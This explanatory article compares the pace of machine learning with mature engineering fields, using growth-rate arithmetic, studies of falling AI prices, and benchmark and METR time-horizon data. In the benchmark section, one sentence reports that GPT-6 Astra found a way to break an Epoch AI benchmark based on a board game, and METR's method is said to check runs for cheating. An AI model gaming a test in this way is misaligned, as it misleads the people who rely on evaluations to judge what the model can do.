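# Why machine learning has advanced faster than other engineering fields

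## What is being compared

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computing that builds systems whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Spam filters, speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use it, and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is ML. The field has improved very quickly since about 2012. Mature engineering fields, such as aeronautical, civil and chemical engineering, have settled basic designs and methods, and they improve slowly and steadily. The claim that ML "progresses faster" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

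### Basic terms

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, transforms the sum slightly and passes it to the next layer. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. A network's architecture is its pattern of calculations, meaning which units feed which others and in what order. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

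Some companies keep their models' parameters secret and sell access to these closed models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the parameters are published. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The best-known example in ML is the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers released about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and a set of test photographs without their labels. Each team trained a model on the training photographs, ran it on the test photographs and sent its answers to a server for scoring.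 The usual score was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five of the model's guesses were wrong. Every team had the same photographs and the same scoring rule, so anyone could see whose method worked better, at least on this task.

### From ImageNet to late 2026

Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. For a long time most researchers in computer vision preferred other methods, and no team entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one with 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep learning models,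 and the winner's error rate was 6.7%.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, already below a trained human's rate of roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. By then the benchmark was saturated, meaning that systems scored so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separated them.

Also in 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, an architecture for handling language. Earlier language networks, such as the LSTM, processed text one word at a time. A Transformer relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large Transformer, and language models became a mass product.

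Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models of late 2026, before its launch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking it for the most impressive thing it could make and getting back a finished video in one attempt, at about the level of a human expert. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but finds important areas where it still falls well behind people.

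METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar unevenness in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is partly because of how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

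### Four claims about speed

Someone who says that ML progresses faster than, say, aeronautical engineering may be making any of these claims:

- Scores rise faster: the best ML system gains more on its benchmarks each year than the best airliner gains in fuel economy.
- A fixed level of performance gets cheaper faster: the cost of answering a given set of exam questions to a given standard falls more steeply than the cost of flying a passenger a given distance.
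- The field publishes more research, or its output of papers grows faster.
- Practical effects arrive sooner: less time passes between a technical advance and a change in how people work, travel or build.

Benchmark scores can rise even when the price of the best results doesn't fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes much of the recent gain on advanced benchmarks to models that cost more to run, even though the price of any given score fell quickly over the same period. Conversely, once a benchmark saturates, its top score hardly moves, but the cost of reaching it can keep falling for years.

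The number of papers published measures a field's activity. It can double because more people join the field, or because researchers split their results into smaller pieces, even if the best system does not improve. A company can also improve its models a great deal without publishing anything.

Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to practical effects than they appear. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included the two top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one index.

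Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same point with data from inside AI companies. The dispute is over a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs for it, that the model completes with a given probability. At 80% success, Naam's benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may arise because Naam derives the benchmark figures from ECI scores instead of testing each model directly, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

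However, generative AI reached mass use faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The claim about practical effects therefore looks strong when measured by number of users, but weaker when measured by the work that a model finishes to a professional standard.

Slow technical progress can also have large effects. A new engine that burns 1% less fuel saves money on every flight from the first day, while a model that doubles its score on a mathematics exam may not change how anyone works.

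### How to compare rates

Any comparison of speed needs a common scale. Let *g* be the growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A quantity that grows by 5% a year has *g* = 1.05, and one that grows tenfold has *g* = 10. The logarithmic rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, and the doubling time follows from it:

logarithmic rate = ln *g*

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g*

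Suppose one hypothetical technology improves tenfold a year and another improves by 5% a year. The fast one has a logarithmic rate of ln 10 = 2.30 a year and doubles every 3.6 months. The slow one has a rate of ln 1.05 = 0.049 a year and doubles in about 14 years. On this scale the first is about 47 times faster, which means the slow technology needs about 47 years to make the improvement the fast one makes in one year. Dividing the growth factors (10 by 1.05) makes the first only 9.5 times faster, and dividing the percentages (900% by 5%) makes it 180 times faster, but neither ratio gives the number of years the slow technology needs.

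For a falling price, *g* is the factor by which the price shrinks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a thirteenfold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score, which comes to 2.56 log points.

Sources often report the same growth in different units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth in compute for training frontier language models as fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Each is equivalent to 1.61 log points a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so multiplying by 2.30 converts orders of magnitude to log points.

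The calculated rate of progress depends heavily on which quantity is measured. In the ImageNet contest, the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, a factor of 12.5. That is 0.36 log points a year, with the error halving about every 23 months. Over the same period, the share of photographs that the winner got right rose from 71.8% to 97.75%, a factor of only 1.36. That is 0.044 log points a year, about an eighth of the rate for error and slightly slower than the invented 5% technology. Both rates are correct, and which one is more useful depends on whether the reader has to correct the mistakes by hand or wants to know how many pictures the system can label.

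Growth factors are meaningless on some scales. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the September 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The index's zero is set by convention, like that of the Celsius scale, so it is meaningless to say that one score is twice another.

Time horizons do have a real zero, but it is a mistake to assume that each doubling is an equal step in ability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take a horizon that doubles every seven months and conclude that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year", and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right if "capable" refers only to the length of the task, though they leave open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. In *On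 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

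### Drivers and correlates

A driver of progress is something whose removal would slow progress, while a correlate merely grows alongside it. The two are hard to tell apart in ML because nearly everything connected with the field has grown since 2012, including chip sales, investment, the number of papers and press coverage. Any of these trends fits the rise in model performance quite well. Fast chips were a driver because the models of 2015 would have been worse without them, whereas press coverage was probably a correlate because much the same models would have been built without it.

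Andrej Karpathy, one of Russakovsky's co-authors, applies this kind of test to the 2012 result. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy argues that AlexNet's architecture and training method would have been "extremely recognizable" to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, in 1989. The hardware and data had changed. Engineers had made chips faster and disks bigger, Google's image search had supplied candidate pictures, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had cleaned up the labels. Karpathy credits the Toronto team with the "final assembly" but can think of no single change that would have produced AlexNet ten years earlier, only support for the many organisations that were gradually improving hardware and software.

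This is one researcher's judgment about one event, and nobody can test what would have happened without the chips. But Russakovsky and colleagues also attribute the change to a combination of plentiful training data, an efficient implementation of the algorithm, and graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. If all three were necessary, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the credit each deserves.

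Spending on machine learning is both a cause and a result of its progress. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models is growing about 3.5-fold a year. Investors pay for this partly because earlier models improved, and their money buys the compute for the next ones. Not all of the growth in spending is therefore an independent cause of progress.

An explanation must also account for the difference between fields. Cheaper computers help people who design aircraft as well as people who train neural networks. A factor explains the gap only if it is stronger in ML than in the mature fields, or if ML benefits more from it.

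There are many possible explanations for machine learning's faster progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists more compute, better algorithms, and larger and higher-quality datasets. Better algorithms include new architectures such as the Transformer. Other explanations are that the field is young, so easy improvements may remain, and that its researchers share data, code and scores. The research community has also grown, and AI systems now do some of the research. Mature fields may also be slow for reasons of their own, such as designs in which many parts must change together before an improvement works.

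## How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

The claim about price is the easiest of the four claims about speed to test across fields. A kilowatt-hour of battery storage, a sequenced genome and a language model's score of 75% on an exam have no common unit of performance, but each has a price, and the logarithmic rates at which those prices fall can be compared directly.

This measure leaves out new abilities, because it tracks only the price of something that was already possible. Prices also include the seller's profit or loss. And someone has to decide what counts as the same performance, which is easy for electricity but hard for language models.

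### The cheapest way to reach a score

In *The plunging price of thought*, Luke Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured what it costs an AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They worked out the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates since 2023. Their main result is the thirteenfold yearly fall in cost that Roodman and Bye report.

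One of the benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 OpenAI released a reasoning model in its o3 series that scored 75% at an average cost of about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, scored as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall in cost at 725-fold.

Across all five benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original price remains after a year, which gives the thirteenfold figure. Prices fell more slowly on the game-based puzzles, at 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year), and faster on mathematics, at 50–52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year). Coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at the same average rate since November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

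The GPQA example is therefore far from typical. At a thirteenfold fall per year, the price would drop about 47-fold (13^1.5) in 18 months, but the actual drop was about 15 times larger.

Some of the difference has to do with how long ago a model first reached the given level of performance. When a level is first reached, its price falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye describe this as half as fast, which is right for the percentages, but in natural logs the rate drops from 4.3 to 1.5 a year, which is closer to a third. If the logarithmic rate declined in a straight line over those two years, the price would fall about 136-fold in the first 18 months, much more than 47-fold but well short of 725-fold.

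Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, and the rate at which older levels get cheaper may be a better measure of technical progress.

### DNA, computing, batteries and electricity

Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of compute, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity fell in the century up to 1973.

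These multiples make sense as ratios of logarithmic rates. Dividing AI's 2.56 log points a year by 18 gives 0.14 for batteries, which means that their price falls by about 13% a year. The same division gives the other rates:

| Technology | AI is faster by a factor of | Log points a year | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | – | 2.56 | 92% | 3.2 months |
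| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 13 months |
| Compute | 6 | 0.43 | 35% | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | 4.9 years |
| Electricity (to 1973) | 54 | 0.047 | 4.6% | 15 years |

*Ode to relentless engineering* (Duraisamy, 2026) puts the fall in the cost of electric-car battery packs at about 90% between 2008 and 2023. That is 14% a year, close to the 13% in the table. Other readings of "18 times faster" don't match this fall. Dividing the growth factors (13 by 18) gives 0.72, which would mean that batteries became more expensive. Dividing the yearly percentages (92% by 18) gives a fall of 5% a year, or a little over half in 15 years.

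The figure for DNA sequencing is harder to check. *Economic AI*, an article from the asset manager Robeco, reports that the cost fell by more than 99% between 2003 and 2013, or at least 37% a year. The 47% in the table is compatible with that but could be somewhat off. Robeco also reports that solar modules became more than 99% cheaper over 30 years. That is at least 14% a year, similar to the rate for batteries and far below the rate for sequencing.

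At electricity's rate of 0.047 log points a year, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls about 115-fold in a century. The same fall takes less than two years at AI's rate of 2.56 log points a year.

Part of AI's lead may come from what the figures track. The battery figures follow the price of the same product, a kilowatt-hour of storage, for decades. The AI figure averages over many levels of performance, and models reach new ones all the time, so it always includes some levels whose prices are in their steep early decline. However, the price of a level of AI performance that models first reached two years ago still falls by 1.5 log points a year. That is about 11 times the rate for batteries, but only 2.4 times the rate for DNA sequencing.

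The sequencing figures also differ slightly from the AI figures in that they measure the cost of producing the data, whereas the AI figures are prices that customers pay. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* explains that the US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks costs at the sequencing centres it funds, for DNA data of a specified quality.

The prices in the series are also not adjusted for inflation. This hardly matters for a technology whose price falls quickly, since correcting for inflation of 3% a year would add only 0.03 log points to the rate. For electricity, 0.03 would be well over half of the rate in the table.

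### The rising price of the best results

AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word that a model reads or writes. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, so a model with a lower price per token can easily cost more per answer.

Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT allowed for this in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price per token at the time, then estimated how the logarithm of the total cost for a given score changed over time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of software engineering), and a set of mock problems from a mathematics contest.

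By this method, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or 1.6 to 2.3 log points. This range covers only the best-value models, those for which no earlier model had both a higher score and a lower price. When the MIT team included every model in the data, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The rate also varied widely with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scores in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is particularly uncertain because it rests on just 19 models.

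Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a 40-fold fall for GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions. That analysis used prices per token, so it didn't account for growth in the number of tokens used. *The Price of Progress* attributes the gap between the estimates partly to this, partly to its own much larger sample of models, and partly to the earlier analysis covering 2023, when the market was new and prices may have dropped unusually fast.

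Gundlach's team estimates that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks, by contrast, rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. With spending per question held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did overall.

The extra expense of reasoning models may be temporary for any particular ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that although these models cost more per use, the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Customers content with last year's best results can wait and pay much less, though those who always want the best available model may save nothing.

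### An average over everything on sale

Statistical agencies often measure inflation by following the prices of the same products from month to month. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied this matched-model method to the posted prices of AI models from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices fell by only about 7% a year (0.07 log points).

Companies seldom change the price of a model once it is on the market. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* makes the same observation about developers of proprietary models. They instead release a better model at a similar price, so a method that tracks the prices of existing products misses the improvement.

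Zhu therefore built a second index that adjusts for quality. It starts from an estimate of each model's capability, θ, based on 4,605 scores across 64 benchmarks. A model gets a high θ if it scores well, especially on hard benchmarks. Zhu then fitted this equation:

ln *p* = α + βθ + δ + ε

Here *p* is a model's price per token in a particular month, α is a constant, β measures how much price rises with capability, and ε is the part the equation doesn't explain. δ has a different value each month, and its change from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used it for computers, with speed and memory in place of θ. Because β changes over time, Zhu fitted the equation to overlapping periods of 13 months and linked the results.

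The quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.89 log points. Better models account for the whole decline, because the average posted price rose by 0.07 log points a year while the gain in capability was equivalent to a price cut of 0.58 log points.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. In Zhu's central estimate, the index didn't fall between January and July 2026. Because the rate depends so heavily on a few releases, it is a poor basis for predicting later years.

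The result is also sensitive to how Zhu treats errors in θ. The method Zhu chose in advance gives 0.51, but it tends to understate the link between price and capability. Ignoring the errors gives 0.89, and a third method gives 0.75. Zhu does not know which method is right for these data.

Contamination may also affect the estimates. It occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training and scores better than it should. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on Zhu's scale, and six of them showed signs consistent with contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but it lowered the estimates from 0.51 to 0.34 and from 0.89 to 0.38. Only the second drop exceeds the margin of error.

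The price index can move so much while the ranking stays the same because the index depends on how far apart the models are, not just on their order. If model B is better than model A and costs the same, the size of the improvement, which a ranking doesn't show, determines how much cheaper capability has become.

In the first version of the paper, from September 2026, Zhu reported faster declines of 0.73 log points a year after adjusting for quality and 0.10 by the matched-model method. That version included August 2026, while the revised one ends in July. August was the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived copies. Almost all the listings changed with the source, and the index fell, although the median price of the 203 models listed in both July and August was unchanged.

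Zhu also withdrew a finding that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The data contain only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply it to all earlier months. Depending on the method, the price per task rose by 0.79 log points a year or fell by 0.48, and every confidence interval includes zero. It is still unclear whether completed tasks are getting cheaper as fast as tokens are.

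### Why the estimates differ

Measured in log points, the thirteenfold fall is five times Zhu's main estimate and 37 times the matched-model figure. A small hypothetical example shows how the same market can produce such different estimates.

Suppose that in January a company sells one model, A, for $10 per million tokens. In July it still sells A at that price. It has also added model B, which is much more capable and also costs $10, and model C, which is exactly as capable as A and costs $1.

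- The matched-model method compares A in January with A in July and finds no change.
- The cheapest way to get A's level of capability has gone from $10 to $1, a fall of 90%.
- The hedonic index uses all the models on sale. A's level of capability now costs $10 from one model and $1 from another. The average of the logarithms corresponds to $3.16, a fall of 68%.

All three results are correct. A customer who switches to C saves 90%, and one who stays with A saves nothing.

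This explains part of the gap between the two studies, but probably not most of it. Zhu also calculated the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which is close to what Emberson and Roodman measured. That price fell by 0.46 log points a year for models above the January 2025 median, and by 0.84 for those in the top quarter. Both rates are still far below Emberson and Roodman's 2.56.

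Another difference is that Emberson and Roodman priced whole answers rather than tokens, and according to Zhu they chose the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. If a new model can reach an old score with less reasoning, the price of an answer falls by more than the price of a token. Gundlach's team found that models use a growing number of tokens, which raises the price of an answer. But that growth is greatest in models that aim for the highest scores, and the cheapest way to reach an old score may not need the extra tokens.

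The measured rate of price decline also depends on how performance is defined. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest model separately on each benchmark, so a small model that is very good at science questions and mediocre at everything else can set the price for science. Zhu's θ combines all the benchmarks, so that model's strength in science counts for less. The price of a narrow ability can therefore fall faster than the price of general capability.

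The studies also cover different models. Emberson and Roodman's data include 87 models that were, at some point between April 2025 and July 2026, the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of them and concludes that those prices cannot test the thirteenfold figure.

Finally, Zhu's index gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one. Zhu had 2025 usage figures for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 log points a year unweighted and by 3.07 when weighted by token usage. The group is small, and Zhu used a simpler version of the index for it. Still, an index that reflected what people buy might fall considerably faster than 0.51 log points a year.

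Whether AI is getting cheaper faster than all of these other technologies depends on the study. Zhu's estimate of 0.51 log points a year is slower than the rate for DNA sequencing (0.64) and only slightly faster than the rate for compute (0.43). *The Price of Progress* estimates a 5- to 10-fold price decline each year, which is 2.5 to 3.6 times as fast as sequencing. AI's lead over batteries and electricity depends less on which estimate is used. Without the six suspect benchmarks, Zhu's main estimate falls to 0.34, still more than twice the rate for batteries. Zhu's estimates for longer periods that begin in 2024 are between 0.23 and 0.31, which also exceed the battery rate. However, the confidence intervals of all these lower estimates include zero.

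The lowest price of reaching a fixed standard seems the better measure for comparing technical progress, because old products still sold at their old prices don't show what engineers can now do. The risk is that a few benchmarks overstate the abilities of the models that reach them cheaply.

### Do investors pay for the fall in prices?

Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objects that prices may have dropped partly because AI companies sell below cost. These companies have lost a lot of money, and their investors have covered the losses. Lehr suspects the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses.

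A constant subsidy wouldn't affect how fast prices fall. If a company always sold its service at half what it cost to run, its prices would fall as fast as its costs. Only a growing subsidy can make prices fall faster than costs, and it would have to grow enormously to explain most of the trend.

At thirteenfold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Suppose companies covered their running costs at the start and sold at half of cost by the end. Costs would then have fallen about 1,100-fold, or 10.3-fold a year. If companies sold at a tenth of cost by the end, costs would still have fallen 6-fold a year. That correction is substantial, but the remaining rate of 1.8 log points a year is nearly three times the rate for DNA sequencing.

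Profit margins can distort the trend in the same way, because a company can lower its price by cutting its margin without improving its technology. *The Price of Progress* uses open-weight models to separate these effects. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Prices of open-weight models fell somewhat more slowly than those of closed ones, which suggests competition accounts for part of the overall decline.

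After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach's team attributes about a 3-fold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data. This was the largest of the three factors they considered. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* likewise finds that prices fell less for models with open licences, and that the falls varied less between levels of quality.

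Open-weight prices only partly solve this problem. A company that runs another developer's model pays nothing toward training it, and the developer may never recover that cost. Buyers of electricity, by contrast, have usually had to pay for building the power station. The fall in AI prices therefore mainly measures how much cheaper it is to run a model of a given quality. A full accounting would also spread the cost of developing the model across its users.

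### Moore's law and Wright's law

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond assembled data on many more technologies than those compared so far for their 2016 paper *How predictable is technological progress?*. Our World in Data reproduces the data in *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*. The series cover years between 1929 and 2013 and include solar panels, nuclear energy and DNA sequencing. Ranking the technologies by cost would be meaningless because their units differ, but their logarithmic rates of change are comparable because they don't depend on the unit. The data end before language models were on sale, so they show how costs behaved in other fields.

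Researchers commonly describe such data with one of two formulas. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. In its general form it makes the price depend on time:

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) · e^(−μ*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the price after *t* years, and μ is the logarithmic rate at which it falls. μ is 2.56 for the price of reaching a given benchmark score and about 0.14 for the price of batteries.

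Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft. Wright's law makes the price depend on experience, which it measures by the total number of units ever produced:

*p*(*x*) = *p*(1) · *x*^(−*w*)

The variable *x* is cumulative production, *p*(1) is the price of the first unit, and *w* measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the price by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, each doubling lowers the price by 20%, however long the doubling takes.

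The two laws give the same curve whenever production grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production grows by *r* log points a year, then *x*(*t*) = *x*(0) · e^(*rt*). Under Wright's formula, the price then falls by *w* · *r* log points a year, which is Moore's law with μ = *wr*. Output of many new technologies grows roughly exponentially, so price data alone often can't show which law applies.

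Under Moore's law, AI's rate of 2.56 is simply a property of the technology. Under Wright's law, it could come from fast learning, fast growth in output, or both. If each doubling of cumulative output cut AI prices by 20%, output would have to double 11.5 times a year, or grow nearly 3,000-fold, for prices to fall thirteenfold. If cumulative output instead grew tenfold a year, each doubling would have to cut prices by 54%. Battery makers with a 20% learning rate would need one doubling about every 17 months to match the fall in battery prices that Duraisamy reports.

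A young industry has an advantage under Wright's law because its cumulative production is still small and can double quickly. An old industry has already made so much that another doubling may take decades, even if its engineers learn just as much from each doubling. Learning rates differ for other reasons, including how many parts of a design must change together.

What counts as production in AI is unclear, however. Tokens are the natural unit of output, but a company doesn't necessarily learn to build a better model by selling more tokens from an old one. Much of the improvement comes from experiments and training new models, so the number of training runs might better measure experience. The choice could change the estimated learning rate a great deal.

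A sharp change in the growth of output would help show which of the two laws fits better. If AI companies ran short of chips and their output stopped growing exponentially, Wright's law predicts that prices would fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate.

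## What benchmark scores show about the pace

Benchmark scores are the main evidence of new abilities, which price data leave out. Scores have risen so fast that many tests stay useful for only a year or two. However, they are hard to convert into a rate of progress that can be compared with, say, gains in airliner fuel economy.

### Why the slope of a score curve is not a rate

A benchmark score depends on the tasks as much as on the model. Designers want a test that separates the best models, so they pick tasks that those models mostly fail. The College Fix reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recently built one such test, Agents' Last Exam, from more than 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations. Every leading model they tried, including Claude Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier.

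Low scores can rise quickly. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by mathematicians. Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, says that leading models scored about 0–5% at first and that models such as OpenAI's o3 soon passed 20%. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a much harder set of about 50 research-level problems. The best Tier 4 score rose from 19% in November 2025 to 31% in January 2026. It reached 98% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name.

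Did progress on Tier 4 speed up during 2026? The answer depends on how one reads the three scores:

| Measure | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 (19% to 31%) | Jan to Sept 2026 (31% to 98%) | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 6.0 | 8.4 | 1.4 times as fast |
| Growth in problems solved, log points per month | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.6 times as fast |
| Fall in problems missed, log points per month | 0.08 | 0.44 | 5.5 times as fast |

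Nobody knows whether the problems that models solved between January and September were harder than the ones they solved before, so there is no reason to prefer any of the three rows over the others. A model that scores 98% can gain at most two more points, so the curve must now flatten, however much better the next models are.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Measuring how fast AI improves requires such a scale. Benchmark scores usually rank models correctly, but a five-point gain can be trivial on one test and enormous on another. For a system that makes scientific discoveries, the step from 0% to 1% might matter more than every later gain, while for a self-driving car the last fraction of a percent matters most.

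High scores can also come from faults in the test. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break an Epoch AI benchmark that uses a board game. The newsletter also announced an Epoch AI programme that audits benchmark quality.

### METR's time horizon

In March 2025, METR's "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" proposed measuring models by their 50% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. Unlike a benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%, this measure has no upper limit.

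METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Then it runs each AI model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

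*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

*P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 would complete 94% of half-hour tasks, 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

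Growth in the horizon has sped up. In METR's original data, it doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Annual growth therefore rose from 3.3-fold to 10-fold, or from 1.19 to 2.31 log points. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's previous update, had already noted tenfold yearly growth. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning came to take up a sizable share of compute spending, but the November figure does not show one yet.

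In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had found for a public model was about an hour. In November 2026 it was 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. These two measurements imply a doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months, but the comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. In METR's January 2026 set of tasks, people had completed only 5 of the 31 that take 8 hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but any set of tasks saturates and has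 to be replaced. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Cotra forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought that was much too conservative. If the new tasks are comparable with the old ones, the forecast was quite good.

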